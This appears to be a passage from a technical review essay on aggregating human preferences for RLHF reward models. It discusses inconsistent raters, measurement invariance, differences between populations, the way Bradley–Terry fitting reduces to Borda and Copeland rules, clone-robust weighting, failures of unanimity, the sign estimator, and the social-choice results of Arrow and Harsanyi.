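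PluriHarms contains evidence that individual ratings follow a pattern. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a rater's scores for 100 prompts and had it predict that person's scores for the other 50. The predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when the model saw the panel's average scores instead. If raters had answered at random, seeing their own scores would not have improved the predictions. The pattern might reflect the rater's values, or just a habit of using the upper or lower part of the scale.

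### Do inconsistent raters lean one way?

In a large panel, unsteady raters' errors cancel only if they fall equally in both directions. Suppose steady raters give a prompt 70 points for harm on average and unsteady raters give it 57. A panel with equal numbers of each averages 63.5, however large it is.

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's harm ratings varied among prompts about one type of harm, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation among random sets of prompts that the person had rated. The half of the raters with lower ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. If high ratios identify unreliable raters, pooling everyone equally makes content look less harmful than reliable raters consider it.

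The ratio compares scores for different prompts, so it doesn't measure whether people repeat their judgments. PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts at many levels of harm. A rater who scores three self-harm prompts 10, 50 and 90 looks less consistent than one who scores them 90, 95 and 100, but may just be distinguishing a request for safety advice from a request for instructions. That rater also has the lower average, so the link between measured inconsistency and leniency may partly result from how the ratio is calculated.

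The paper's most prominent result is that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority judgment for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers simulated panels of five and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. According to an appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) changed category when the panels contained only raters with low ratios. Another 11 changed when the panels contained only raters with high ratios, and the 18.6% seems to include both sets of changes.

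Even the lower figure shows that the choice of raters can change a safety label. But it doesn't show that the filtered label is more accurate, or that inconsistency caused the change. PluriHarms concentrates on borderline prompts, where small panels will often disagree anyway. Filtering out a random half of the raters would show how many labels change by chance.

Developers can't avoid the problem by screening raters for a certain type of person. In a statistical model that included raters' demographic, political and psychological traits, none was more than weakly related to the ratio.

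### Noise, inattention and cost

One objection Ghafouri and colleagues consider is that richer noise models could absorb the inconsistencies, for example by giving each rater a separate reliability level. They reply that the four types need different remedies, and a single noise term would hide which remedy applies. It would treat an answer that carries no information the same as one that is informative only for a particular wording.

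This reply is more convincing for some prompts than for others. If raters choose between two greetings at random, a noise model gives the greetings equal scores, which is arguably right because nobody cares which one the language model uses. Random choices do more harm when one response is better, such as when raters fail to notice dangerous medical advice. Their choices then look like those of people who see little difference between the two answers, and collecting more of the same data can't show which explanation is correct. The researchers also argue that a standard noise model doesn't account for the lean towards lower harm ratings, but a model that estimates each rater's strictness could correct a constant lean.

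Another objection is that the raters were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks, and that their frequency depends on the wording and content of the prompts. For example, two requests for help with disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems differ mainly in technical vocabulary, but one rater gave them harm scores of 100 and 0. On this pair, 24% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, compared with 5% on a pair of innocuous questions about executives at Goldman Sachs. Still, PRISM took participants 70 minutes on average, and someone who passes every attention check may lose concentration over a greeting, so inattention could explain some of the cases classified as non-attitudes.

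Developers may also object to the cost of testing for consistency. The paper's cheapest proposal is to repeat about 5% of the items, with at least 20 others in between so that raters are less likely to remember their first answer. This would cost \$250 on a \$5,000 project with 10,000 ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how common the problem is in other datasets or how much it affects trained models.

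### What unsteady judgments do to a reward model

Nobody has yet established that filtering or reweighting raters by consistency produces a better reward model. The nearest evidence comes from *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), in which Wu trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset after randomly reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses was much more sensitive. It halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for a small model, and when about 33% were reversed for a larger one.

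The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. If 10% of labels flip at random, a win rate of 90% becomes 82%, and a win rate of 75% becomes 70%. The better response still wins more often, so accuracy hardly changes. But the score gaps shrink from 2.20 and 1.10 to 1.52 and 0.85. The larger gap falls from twice the smaller one to 1.8 times, so random errors compress large gaps more than small ones as well as changing the unit.

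Errors on close pairs did the most damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest margins, the reward model changed its preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% after reversing the 30% with the largest margins. The experiment probably exaggerates the damage from real errors because it reversed every label in the selected group. Real raters are also least consistent on close pairs, but even someone choosing at random would agree with the better label half the time.

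Wu also tested how well people know their own choices. Fifty participants chose the better of two responses, then explained their choice on a page that sometimes showed the rejected response as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps, and many praised the response they had rejected. This casts doubt on raters' explanations but is weaker evidence about their choices, because the swap came after the choice. Some participants who missed a swap gave reasons that fitted the response they had actually chosen, and might well have chosen it again.

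### When "helpful" means different things

Suppose someone who has just lost a job asks a language model what to do. One response explains unemployment benefits, another offers sympathy, and a third lists three things to do tomorrow. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative prefers the first, one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive prefers the second, and one who takes it to mean actionable prefers the third. Each rater may make the same choice again a month later, even though the three understand "helpful" differently.

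These raters violate measurement invariance, the property that a question measures the same thing in every group that answers it. *Position* (2025), a different paper about giving language models tests designed for humans, calls this property necessary for valid comparisons between populations. Consistency checks can't detect the violation because each rater's answers are steady. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that such ratings reflect genuine preferences, but about something other than what the developer meant to measure.

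Researchers look for the problem with an analysis of differential item functioning. A question functions differently in two groups if their members answer it differently even when they are alike in whatever the question is supposed to measure. In an educational test, this means comparing students of equal ability. A developer could adapt the idea to model responses as follows:

1. Two panels score the same responses for accuracy, warmth, practical use and helpfulness.
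2. The developer finds responses that both panels score alike on the first three questions.
3. If one panel still gives the warm but uninformative responses much higher marks for helpfulness, "helpful" functions differently in the two panels.

The result wouldn't show why the panels differed. They might understand the word differently, in which case the developer should rewrite the instructions. Or they might agree on its meaning but disagree about how much warmth helps someone in trouble, in which case the developer has to decide what to do about a real disagreement. Interviews with raters can help tell the two apart. This is hardest when raters only choose which response is "better", since deciding what makes a response better is part of having a preference.

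### Testing for a common unit and zero

Even groups that have the same quality in mind can use the scale differently. A standard model writes a person's mark as

$$s=\nu_g+\lambda_g\,\theta+\varepsilon_g$$

where $\theta$ is the quality that the question measures and $g$ is the person's group. The intercept $\nu_g$ is the group's average mark when $\theta$ is zero, the loading $\lambda_g$ is the number of points the mark rises for each unit of $\theta$, and $\varepsilon_g$ is noise.

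Weak (or metric) invariance requires equal loadings, which give the groups a common unit, so we can compare the gaps between their ratings. Strong invariance also requires equal intercepts, which give the groups a common zero, so we can compare their average ratings. Strict invariance also requires the noise to have the same spread in each group.

*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) tested these conditions on hate-speech ratings by people above and below age 33. Requiring both age groups to have the same loadings, and then the same intercepts, did not significantly worsen the model's fit ($p=0.36$ and $p=0.82$). Requiring equal noise did significantly worsen it ($p=0.00003$), mainly because of the questions about violent tendencies and groundless accusations. The results therefore show no sign that the two groups used different units or zeros, although small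 differences can go undetected in a modest sample.

Unequal noise does little harm when researchers average ratings over many people. It matters much more when they fit scores to choices, because the noise determines the unit of the scores. Two panels can therefore pass the test for comparing average ratings and still produce reward models with different units.

Some models estimate differences between raters along with the scores. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) combines ten questions about each online comment into one interval score. The model assumes that

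$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}}=\theta-\delta-\alpha-\tau_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that a rater gives a comment the label $k$ on one question, and $\theta$ is the comment's score. The other terms are the question's difficulty $\delta$, the rater's severity $\alpha$ and the difficulty $\tau_k$ of reaching label $k$ from the one below. Estimating $\alpha$ corrects for raters who are stricter or more lenient throughout, but not for a rater who is strict about insults and lenient about threats, or who has a different definition of hate speech.

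### How much do populations differ?

PRISM was an early study of who prefers which language models. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples of about 300 in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. The researchers asked for some conversations about the participants' values and some about controversial subjects, where they expected the most disagreement.

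The ranking of the language models depended on who took part. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama-7b placed seven spots lower among participants in Asia, Mistral-7b seven spots higher in Africa, and PaLM 2 four spots lower in the United States. No language model suited everyone, and even the one the US sample chose most often won only 45% of the times it appeared among the four opening responses. When the researchers simulated letting only men choose a model for everyone, the result was usually worse for people who weren't men.

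These differences between regions are hard to interpret. Random samples of 100 participants also produced very different rankings, so a shift of several places in a small regional group may be due to chance. Rankings also changed with the topic, and participants wrote their own prompts, so regional differences may partly reflect what people asked about. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that slider scores are noisier than rankings and harder to compare between people. Their participants all spoke English and were disproportionately White, Western and educated. *PRISM-X* (2026), which tests fine-tuning for individual users, still uses the dataset.

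Giving everyone the same prompts and responses removes the difference in topics. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) did this in a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Professional translators prepared 60 everyday prompts. Each participant saw 20 of them and chose among four responses. The researchers had selected three of the four to express contrasting values, such as tradition or individual choice. Preferences varied widely within every country, so a national average describes many of its people badly.

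The survey also showed that the available responses can hide disagreement. One grieving user might want a response that draws on faith, and another might want a secular one. But when Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses from a language model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. If two populations disagreed about tradition, their choices from the other 85% could not show it. Asking the model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%.

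The Community Alignment dataset, collected with this method, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, whereas in PRISM only one person judged the responses to each prompt.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) argues that PRISM over-represents Western and highly educated people, and that Community Alignment covers too few countries outside the West. Its alternative dataset draws on a survey of values in 92 countries. Language models turned the answers of 2,000 people in 20 of those countries into about 500,000 synthetic preferences between responses. In a test on five countries, a simple classifier identified a person's country from the original survey answers 89% of the time and from the synthetic preferences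 78% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But no survey participant saw a model response. The language models also received each person's demographic profile, so some of the national differences in the synthetic data may come from what the models associate with those profiles.

Countries can be easy to tell apart even when people inside each one disagree a lot, because many small differences add up. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another answer yes to each of 41 unrelated questions. Guessing someone's country from one answer would be right only 60% of the time, but guessing from all 41 would be right about 90% of the time. A reward model that learned the majority answers in one of these countries would still disagree with 40% of the people there on each question.

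Differences in ratings within one country can be hard to predict from demographics. In PluriHarms, the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. Features of the prompts explained 27%. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, and more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. So a panel that matches the census on age, sex and ethnicity may still differ from the public in ways that affect its ratings.

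### What two panels would need to share a scale

Suppose one panel prefers response A to B 75% of the time and another 90% of the time. The fitted reward gaps are 1.10 and 2.20. The second panel may care more about the difference, judge more carefully, disagree less among themselves or understand the question differently. A developer would need several kinds of evidence to find out whether the gaps are comparable.

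Both panels would have to judge some of the same responses to the same prompts, just as people in different countries judge some of the same health states in surveys. Otherwise, a difference between the panels' ratings could be due entirely to differences in the prompts and responses they were given. The shared responses also need to vary in ways the panels might disagree about.

Ratings from two panels can be compared only if the instructions and answer format match in meaning as well as wording. Community Alignment used English instructions for everyone, which avoids translation errors but relies on raters in five countries understanding the English in the same way. A fixed example at each end of the scale, as in PluriHarms, can help if both panels consider the examples equally extreme.

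Each rater would also need to judge some items twice, to distinguish noise from lasting disagreement. In the first panel, every rater might choose A three times out of four, which is noise, or three-quarters of the raters might always choose A and the rest always B, which is a lasting disagreement. Both produce a gap of 1.10. In the second case, pooling settles the disagreement by an unstated voting rule.

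Finally, the developer would have to test for invariance instead of assuming it. For ratings, this means checking that the panels share a unit and a zero. For scores fitted to choices, it also means checking that the panels have the same noise, or estimating each panel's noise and correcting for it. PRISM can't be used for this because its raters had no prompts in common. Community Alignment's 2,582 shared prompts are a place to start, though its raters chose a preferred response instead of scoring each one. They explained 44% of their choices in writing, which might help show whether people in different countries judged by the same criteria.

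## What does the pooled score stand for when raters disagree?

Raters can want different things even when each is consistent and all understand the question the same way. Pooling their choices then works like an election, but developers rarely state the voting rule.

### The Borda theorem

Take one prompt, and let $P(y\succ z)$ be the share of raters who prefer response $y$ to response $z$. Assume that the developer knows these shares exactly, draws both responses in each comparison from the same distribution $D$, and fits a separate score for each response instead of computing scores with a network. The fitted scores then rank the responses by Borda score. The Borda score of $y$ is the average of $P(y\succ z)$ over responses $z$ drawn at random from $D$. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed this rule for elections in eighteenth-century France.

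The proof is short. At the best fit, as in the earlier example of inconsistent win rates, each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$. The left-hand side is $f(r(y))$, where $f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[\sigma(t-r(z))]$. The function $f$ is the same for every response, and it is increasing because raising $t$ raises every term in the average. So if one response has a higher Borda score than another, it also has a higher fitted score.

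The argument does not require the Bradley–Terry model to be true, but the best scores must be finite. The squared penalty described earlier guarantees this without changing the ranking.

Halpern and colleagues find the equation in the original papers by Zermelo and by Bradley and Terry, and in three later ones, all of which assume that the model is true. Lowell Anderson and colleagues published the ranking result in roughly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) restated it for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They apply it to any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they were following.

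### Adding a response can change the winner

A response's Borda score depends on which other responses it is ranked against. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, and the developer then adds B′, a copy of B with a typing error. The 60% rank the responses A, B, B′, and the other 40% rank them B, B′, A.

| Response | Borda score without B′ | Fitted score without B′ | Borda score with B′ | Fitted score with B′ |
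|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | −0.41 | 70% | 0.31 |
| B′ | – | – | 20% | −1.24 |

(Both fits set A's score to 0.) Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but B now ranks first because it wins every comparison with its flawed copy. The fitted scores predict that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. Training can magnify the error. If the starting model gave A and B equal probability and $\beta$ were 0.1, the optimal policy would give B about 21 times the probability of A.

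Borda's rule also gives raters a reason to lie, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF shares this weakness. If more than a third of A's supporters claimed to prefer the version with the typing error over B, B's Borda score would drop below 60% and A would win again.

Adding a copy of an option can change which option scores highest, even if raters can't tell the copies apart. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 75% prefer B to C. A has a Borda score of 60% and B has 57.5%. If we add an identical copy of C, A stays at 60% but B rises to 63.3%, because B beats C by a wider margin than A does and the comparison with C now counts twice.

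Near-copies are common in preference data because language models write the candidate responses and tend to produce the same few answers in many wordings. How many versions of an answer end up in the data depends on how the developer sampled and filtered responses, which raters do not control.

### Giving near-copies less weight

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose a way to fit a reward model that changes little when near-copies of a response are added to the data. They treat each response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. They multiply the loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses, so the fitted model ranks responses by a weighted version of the Borda score.

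For example, suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, and responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a fourth response at (0.9, 1), right beside the third, its weight is 0.395 and the third's falls to 0.025. Together the two have 0.42, not much more than the third had alone, and the weights of the first two fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. In the example with two copies of C, sharing C's weight between the copies puts A back in first place.

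Procaccia and colleagues demonstrated the effect in text by having GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Under the ordinary fit, descriptions featuring romance had the highest average score, but adding near-copies to the data moved art to the top. Under the weighted fit, the averages stayed about the same when the near-copies were added. The researchers designed this case to show the problem and don't claim to know how often it arises. Their theory also assumes that every pair of responses is compared many times, whereas most responses in real datasets appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses first and treating each group as one candidate.

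The method's guarantee assumes that a rater's utility changes gradually from one response to a similar one, so that raters split about evenly between near-copies. A typing error that every rater notices breaks this assumption. If A has a weight of one half, and B and B′ have a quarter each, the weighted Borda scores are 55% for A and 57.5% for B (counting a response's comparison with itself as a tie), so B still wins. The weighting puts A back in first place only if fewer than 90% of raters prefer B to B′.

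The result also depends on how the developer measures similarity. Developers usually use the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent texts. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" may have similar embeddings, but a doctor would not consider them duplicates. Halpern and colleagues observe that the method replaces the task of finding duplicates with that of specifying when two responses count as close.

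### The case for Borda

The arithmetic would be the same if B′ were not a copy. Let A be an answer full of jokes, B a plain, friendly answer and C a curt one. If 60% of raters rank them A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, the Borda scores for A, B and C are again 60%, 70% and 20%. B's win is easier to defend here because every rater puts B first or second, while 40% put A last.

The usual defense of Borda's rule, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, is that it favors breadth of acceptability over depth of support. It tends to select compromises that no group strongly objects to over polarizing responses, which may suit a company that has to serve everybody with one model. Critics reply that it rewards blandness, because an answer that many people love and many others dislike can lose to one that nobody minds.

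Both sides of this argument assume that the candidates are real alternatives. The same percentages can come from a sensible compromise or from an accident of sampling, and the only way to tell which is to read the responses.

### Taking a majority vote first

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair and fit the reward model to the results. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule. A 60% majority enters the data as if it were unanimous, so the average share of raters who prefer a response to its rivals becomes the share of rivals it beats by majority. Ranking responses by that share is called Copeland's rule. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, credit Xiao and colleagues with reaching the same rule in 2025 by weighting the Bradley–Terry loss according to which side has the majority.

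In the typing-error example, A beats both B and B′ by majority, so A comes first under Copeland's rule with or without B′. But this result depends on the majority of the whole population, and developers usually ask only a few people about each pair. If three raters drawn at random vote on each comparison between A and B, A wins the majority 65% of the time, up from 60% with one rater. A's Borda score is then 65% and B's is 68%, so B still comes first. With five raters per comparison, A comes first, 68% to 66%. Labels from small panels therefore produce something between Borda's rule and Copeland's.

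Copeland's rule counts a 51% majority the same as a 99% majority. It discards the size of the majority before fitting begins, which is a drawback for a developer who wants the score gaps to reflect how many people prefer a response.

### How a reward model can overrule everyone

If everyone prefers X to Y, both rules rank X higher, a property economists call Pareto optimality, or unanimity. Anyone who prefers Y to some third response must also prefer X to it, so X does at least as well as Y against every other response and wins their direct comparison.

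Reward models compute all scores with the same weights instead of fitting each response's score separately, so a change that improves the fit to one comparison can worsen the fit to another. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that when a reward model computes a weighted sum of fixed features, fitting it with the logistic loss, or with any of a broad family of convex losses, can score one response below another even though every rater prefers the first.

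Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain how this happens with a single rater in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. In a numerical version of their example, the score is a weighted sum of two features, detail and accuracy, and the squares of the two weights must add up to 1. Response B has 0 on both features. Compared with B, response A has 1 more unit of detail, and response C has 0.1 units less detail but 0.1 units more accuracy. The rater values a unit of accuracy at 1 and a unit of detail at 0.5, so A is worth 0.5, C is worth 0.05 and B is worth 0.

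The best fit gives detail a weight of 0.998 and accuracy a weight of only 0.055. Response A differs from B and C mainly in detail, and by a lot, so a large weight on detail lowers the loss on two of the three comparisons. B and C differ only slightly, so the third comparison has little effect on the total loss. C then scores −0.09, below B, although the only rater prefers C to B.

Developers don't normally fix the size of the weights in this way, but disagreement between raters has a similar effect. When raters split over a pair, some of them will have chosen whichever response scores lower, and the loss on their choices grows with the gap between the scores. This keeps the weights small, so using more weight to fit some comparisons leaves less for others.

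Unanimity can still fail when the model is more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for scores computed by a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units and suitably bounded weights. Their counterexamples get larger as the model gets more flexible. The one for polynomials of degree $d$ uses $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is 4 for a linear score and 112 for degree 10. The two responses the model misorders also have almost identical features. So the theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that large reward models often contradict a preference all raters share. Large reward models also learn their features during training, which the linear theory leaves out.

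Hollender and Kraiczy consider a case where the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One response can easily be better than another on all of them, and a fitted score could still prefer the response that is less helpful and more toxic. Unanimity can therefore matter in this case, even if it seems too rare to be important among thousands of human raters.

Ge and colleagues also show that, under suitable assumptions, linear scores respect unanimity if the differences between compared responses are all the same size and point equally often in every direction of the feature space. Real datasets won't meet this condition exactly, but the result suggests that developers could reduce violations of unanimity by choosing which pairs to compare. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that outputs a linear score and uses only the majority's choice on each pair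 must sometimes violate unanimity, so taking majority votes first doesn't solve the problem. They propose a version of Copeland's rule that fills the ranking from the top and accepts a response only if a linear score can place it there without contradicting a unanimous preference.

Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far a linear score is from respecting both unanimous and majority preferences. They adjust each response's linear score and find the smallest total adjustment that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. New responses have no adjustment, so a second method also penalizes the linear score for each preference it gets wrong. On the Machine Deliberation dataset, the second method's linear scores violated 16% fewer of these preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit.

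Sometimes no set of scores can match what most raters prefer. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each response has a Borda score of 50%, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score, as if raters were indifferent. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that richer features can reveal more of these cycles. Features too coarse to separate A from C hide the cycle, and even with richer features that separate them, a single score per response can't reproduce all three majorities.

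### Strong preferences and weak ones

The choices of steady raters also contain no information about how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer responses that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose leaving it out raises utility by 1 point for each of these users, who make up 70% of the total, and lowers it by 5 points for each of the other 30%. If a point means the same for everyone, average utility falls by 0.8. But the response without the grant wins 70% of comparisons, so the fitted model scores it 0.85 points higher, and would do so even if each member of the minority lost 500 points.

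Inconsistent choices recover some of the missing information. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, analyze this kind of example on the assumption that each user's own choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. A user who gains 1 point then picks the response without the grant 73% of the time, and a user who loses 5 points picks it 0.7% of the time. Overall, it wins

$$0.7\times 0.731+0.3\times 0.007\approx 51.4\%$$

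of comparisons, so its fitted lead is about 0.055 points. The lead has shrunk but still has the wrong sign. If the minority lost 500 points each, average utility would fall by 149.3, but the fitted lead would only drop to 0.047, because users who already reject a response almost every time can't reject it much more often.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the same limit in terms of percentiles. A response's Borda score is the share of candidates that a rater considers worse than it, averaged over all raters. Someone who considers a response disastrous can do no more than rank it last. This limit hurts low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving extra influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

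Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit ranks responses by average utility if raters' departures from the average are independent from one response to the next and have the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response. Normal and uniform distributions both qualify. Advice about the Pell Grant doesn't meet the same-distribution condition because people differ far more over it than over most other advice.

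A better loss function can't solve the problem in general. A win rate of 51.4% could also come from a population in which every user gains 0.055 points from leaving out the grant, so that leaving it out would be an improvement. The comparisons look identical in the two populations, so any method must give the same answer for both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by average utility from such data, however many comparisons it has. Procaccia and colleagues show that even with two raters and two responses, the error in the estimated averages can be arbitrarily large.

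### Which raters count for more

Aouad and colleagues also work out how much influence the fit gives each rater. They assume that a rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, with weights $\theta$ that differ between raters. They also assume that the difference $X$ between the features of two compared responses follows a normal distribution with mean zero. The fitted weights then point in the same direction as

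$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[w(\theta)\,\theta\big],\qquad w(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_X\big[p\,(1-p)\big],\quad p=\sigma(X^\top\theta)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the rater chooses the first response. The product $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a rater who is equally likely to choose either response and about 0.01 for one who chooses the same response 99% of the time. The fit gives less weight to more decisive raters, whereas a true average would weight every rater's $\theta$ equally.

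Suppose two raters have the same tastes, but the gap in utility between two responses is typically 1 point for the first rater and 10 points for the second. In a true average, the second rater would have ten times the influence of the first. By this formula, the second has only 1.9 times the influence. Even stronger preferences would add almost nothing, because the product $w(\theta)\,\theta$ levels off at a fixed size as the weight $w(\theta)$ shrinks to zero. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they write that the fit ignores the most decisive raters in the limit.

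The exact formula assumes that features are normally distributed, which real features may not be. The Pell Grant example shows the same ceiling without that assumption. However much a minority member loses, their choices can offset those of at most 2.2 majority members.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a sign estimator, which uses a different loss. It fits scores to put the chosen response first in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of how large the score gaps are. It recovers the order of the average utilities if raters' departures from the average are symmetric, meaning that a departure in one direction is as common as an equal departure in the other. The response with the higher average utility then wins more than half of its comparisons with the other response, so ranking each pair by majority preference gives the correct order.

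Symmetry alone doesn't make the ordinary fit correct. In a counterexample from the paper (feature names added here), half the raters value a unit of accuracy at 2 and of brevity at −1. The other half value accuracy at 0 and brevity at 1. The average values are therefore 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity. But the raters who like brevity have weaker preferences overall, so the ordinary fit gives them more weight and makes brevity worth 23% as much as accuracy. The sign estimator correctly gives brevity a weight of 0.

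Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. Each was a "digital twin", a language model prompted with one real person's answers to a long survey. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one response to another in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted feature weights to each twin's estimates, treated these weights as the twin's true preferences, and generated training data from them. They then measured the angle between the estimated and true average weights, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means the two are unrelated. The sign estimator reduced this angle from 63° with the ordinary fit to 41°, and reduced the share of pairs ranked differently from the true average from about 12% to 8%.

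The twins' preferences were not symmetric, so the method can help even when its main assumption fails. But an error of 41° is still large, and the twins were more alike than many groups of people would be. On average, the chance of preferring a response differed by only about 10 percentage points between two twins. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between the twins, both methods got worse and the sign estimator's lead grew. The sign estimator is harder to fit because the number of wrongly ordered pairs changes in jumps, so the researchers used a smooth approximation that became steeper during training. Using the logistic loss as the approximation would bring back the ordinary fit.

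In the Pell Grant example, the sign estimator makes the same mistake as the ordinary fit. The average change in utility is −0.8. 70% of users are 1.8 points above that average and 30% are 4.2 points below it, so the distribution is far from symmetric. The response without the grant wins 51.4% of comparisons, and the sign estimator ranks it first. To rank the responses correctly, a developer would need to know how much the 30% lose, in units comparable with the other users' gains.

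## Can one rater's scale be set equal to another's?

Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, score two responses, A and B. Ana gives A 4 points and B 1 point, and Ben gives A 0 points and B 2 points. Response A has the higher total, 4 to 3. If we double Ben's scores, they describe his preferences just as well as before, but B now has the higher total, 5 to 4.

Adding 5 to both of Ben's original scores would leave A ahead in total. But it would change the choice of a developer who picks the response with the highest minimum score, to protect the least satisfied rater. On the original scores, the developer would pick B, because its lowest score is 1 and A's is 0. After the addition, the developer would pick A, whose lowest score is now 4. Adding up scores therefore requires raters to share a unit, while protecting the worst-off rater requires their levels to be comparable. Economists call this the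 problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility.

### Arrow's refusal

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that comparisons of utility between people are meaningless. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow asked how a society could rank its options without them. He assumed that measuring utility doesn't help to judge social welfare, so only each person's ranking can be used. He then required a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a social ranking, responds positively to people's preferences, allows any outcome that everyone wants and has no dictator. He also required independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

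No rule meets all these conditions when there are at least three options. To see why for two people, suppose the rule ranks A above B whenever Ana prefers A to B and Ben prefers B to A. Let Ana rank the responses A, B, C and let Ben rank them B, C, A. The rule then puts A above B, and it puts B above C because both people do. It must therefore put A above C, even though Ben prefers C to A. By independence, it must do the same whenever Ana prefers A to C and Ben prefers C to A. Repeating the argument for the other pairs shows that Ana is a dictator.

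The rule therefore can't favor either rater, and must tie two responses whenever the raters disagree about which is better. But if Ana ranks the responses A, B, C and Ben ranks them C, A, B, the rule ties A with C and C with B. A and B should then also tie, even though both raters prefer A to B.

Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem holds even if we measure each rater's preferences on a perfect interval scale, as long as we can't compare one rater's scale with another's. Roberts (2006) explains why in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. An interval scale lets us compare a rater's gap between A and B with the same rater's gap between A and C, but Arrow's independence condition requires us to ignore C when choosing between A and B, so we can't use the extra information.

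### Harsanyi's weighted sum

John Harsanyi reached a more constructive result in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). Suppose that each person ranks lotteries by their expected utility, and that society does the same. Suppose also that society follows any preference or indifference that everyone shares. The social score of an option $y$ must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, up to an added constant:

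$$W(y)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(y)$$

The reason is similar to the one behind Whitfill and Slocum's uniqueness theorem. Mixing two lotteries averages both the individual utilities and the social score, so the relation between them must be linear. The result fits language models well because a policy that chooses responses at random is a lottery.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights $w_i$. With Ana and Ben's original scores, A ranks higher if the weights are equal, and B ranks higher if Ben's weight is twice Ana's. Both weightings satisfy every assumption. Doubling Ben's utilities and halving his weight also leaves $W$ unchanged, so "equal weights" means nothing until someone fixes the units. Aouad and colleagues cite the theorem to justify maximizing raters' average utility, but taking an average also requires fixing the units and setting the weights equal.

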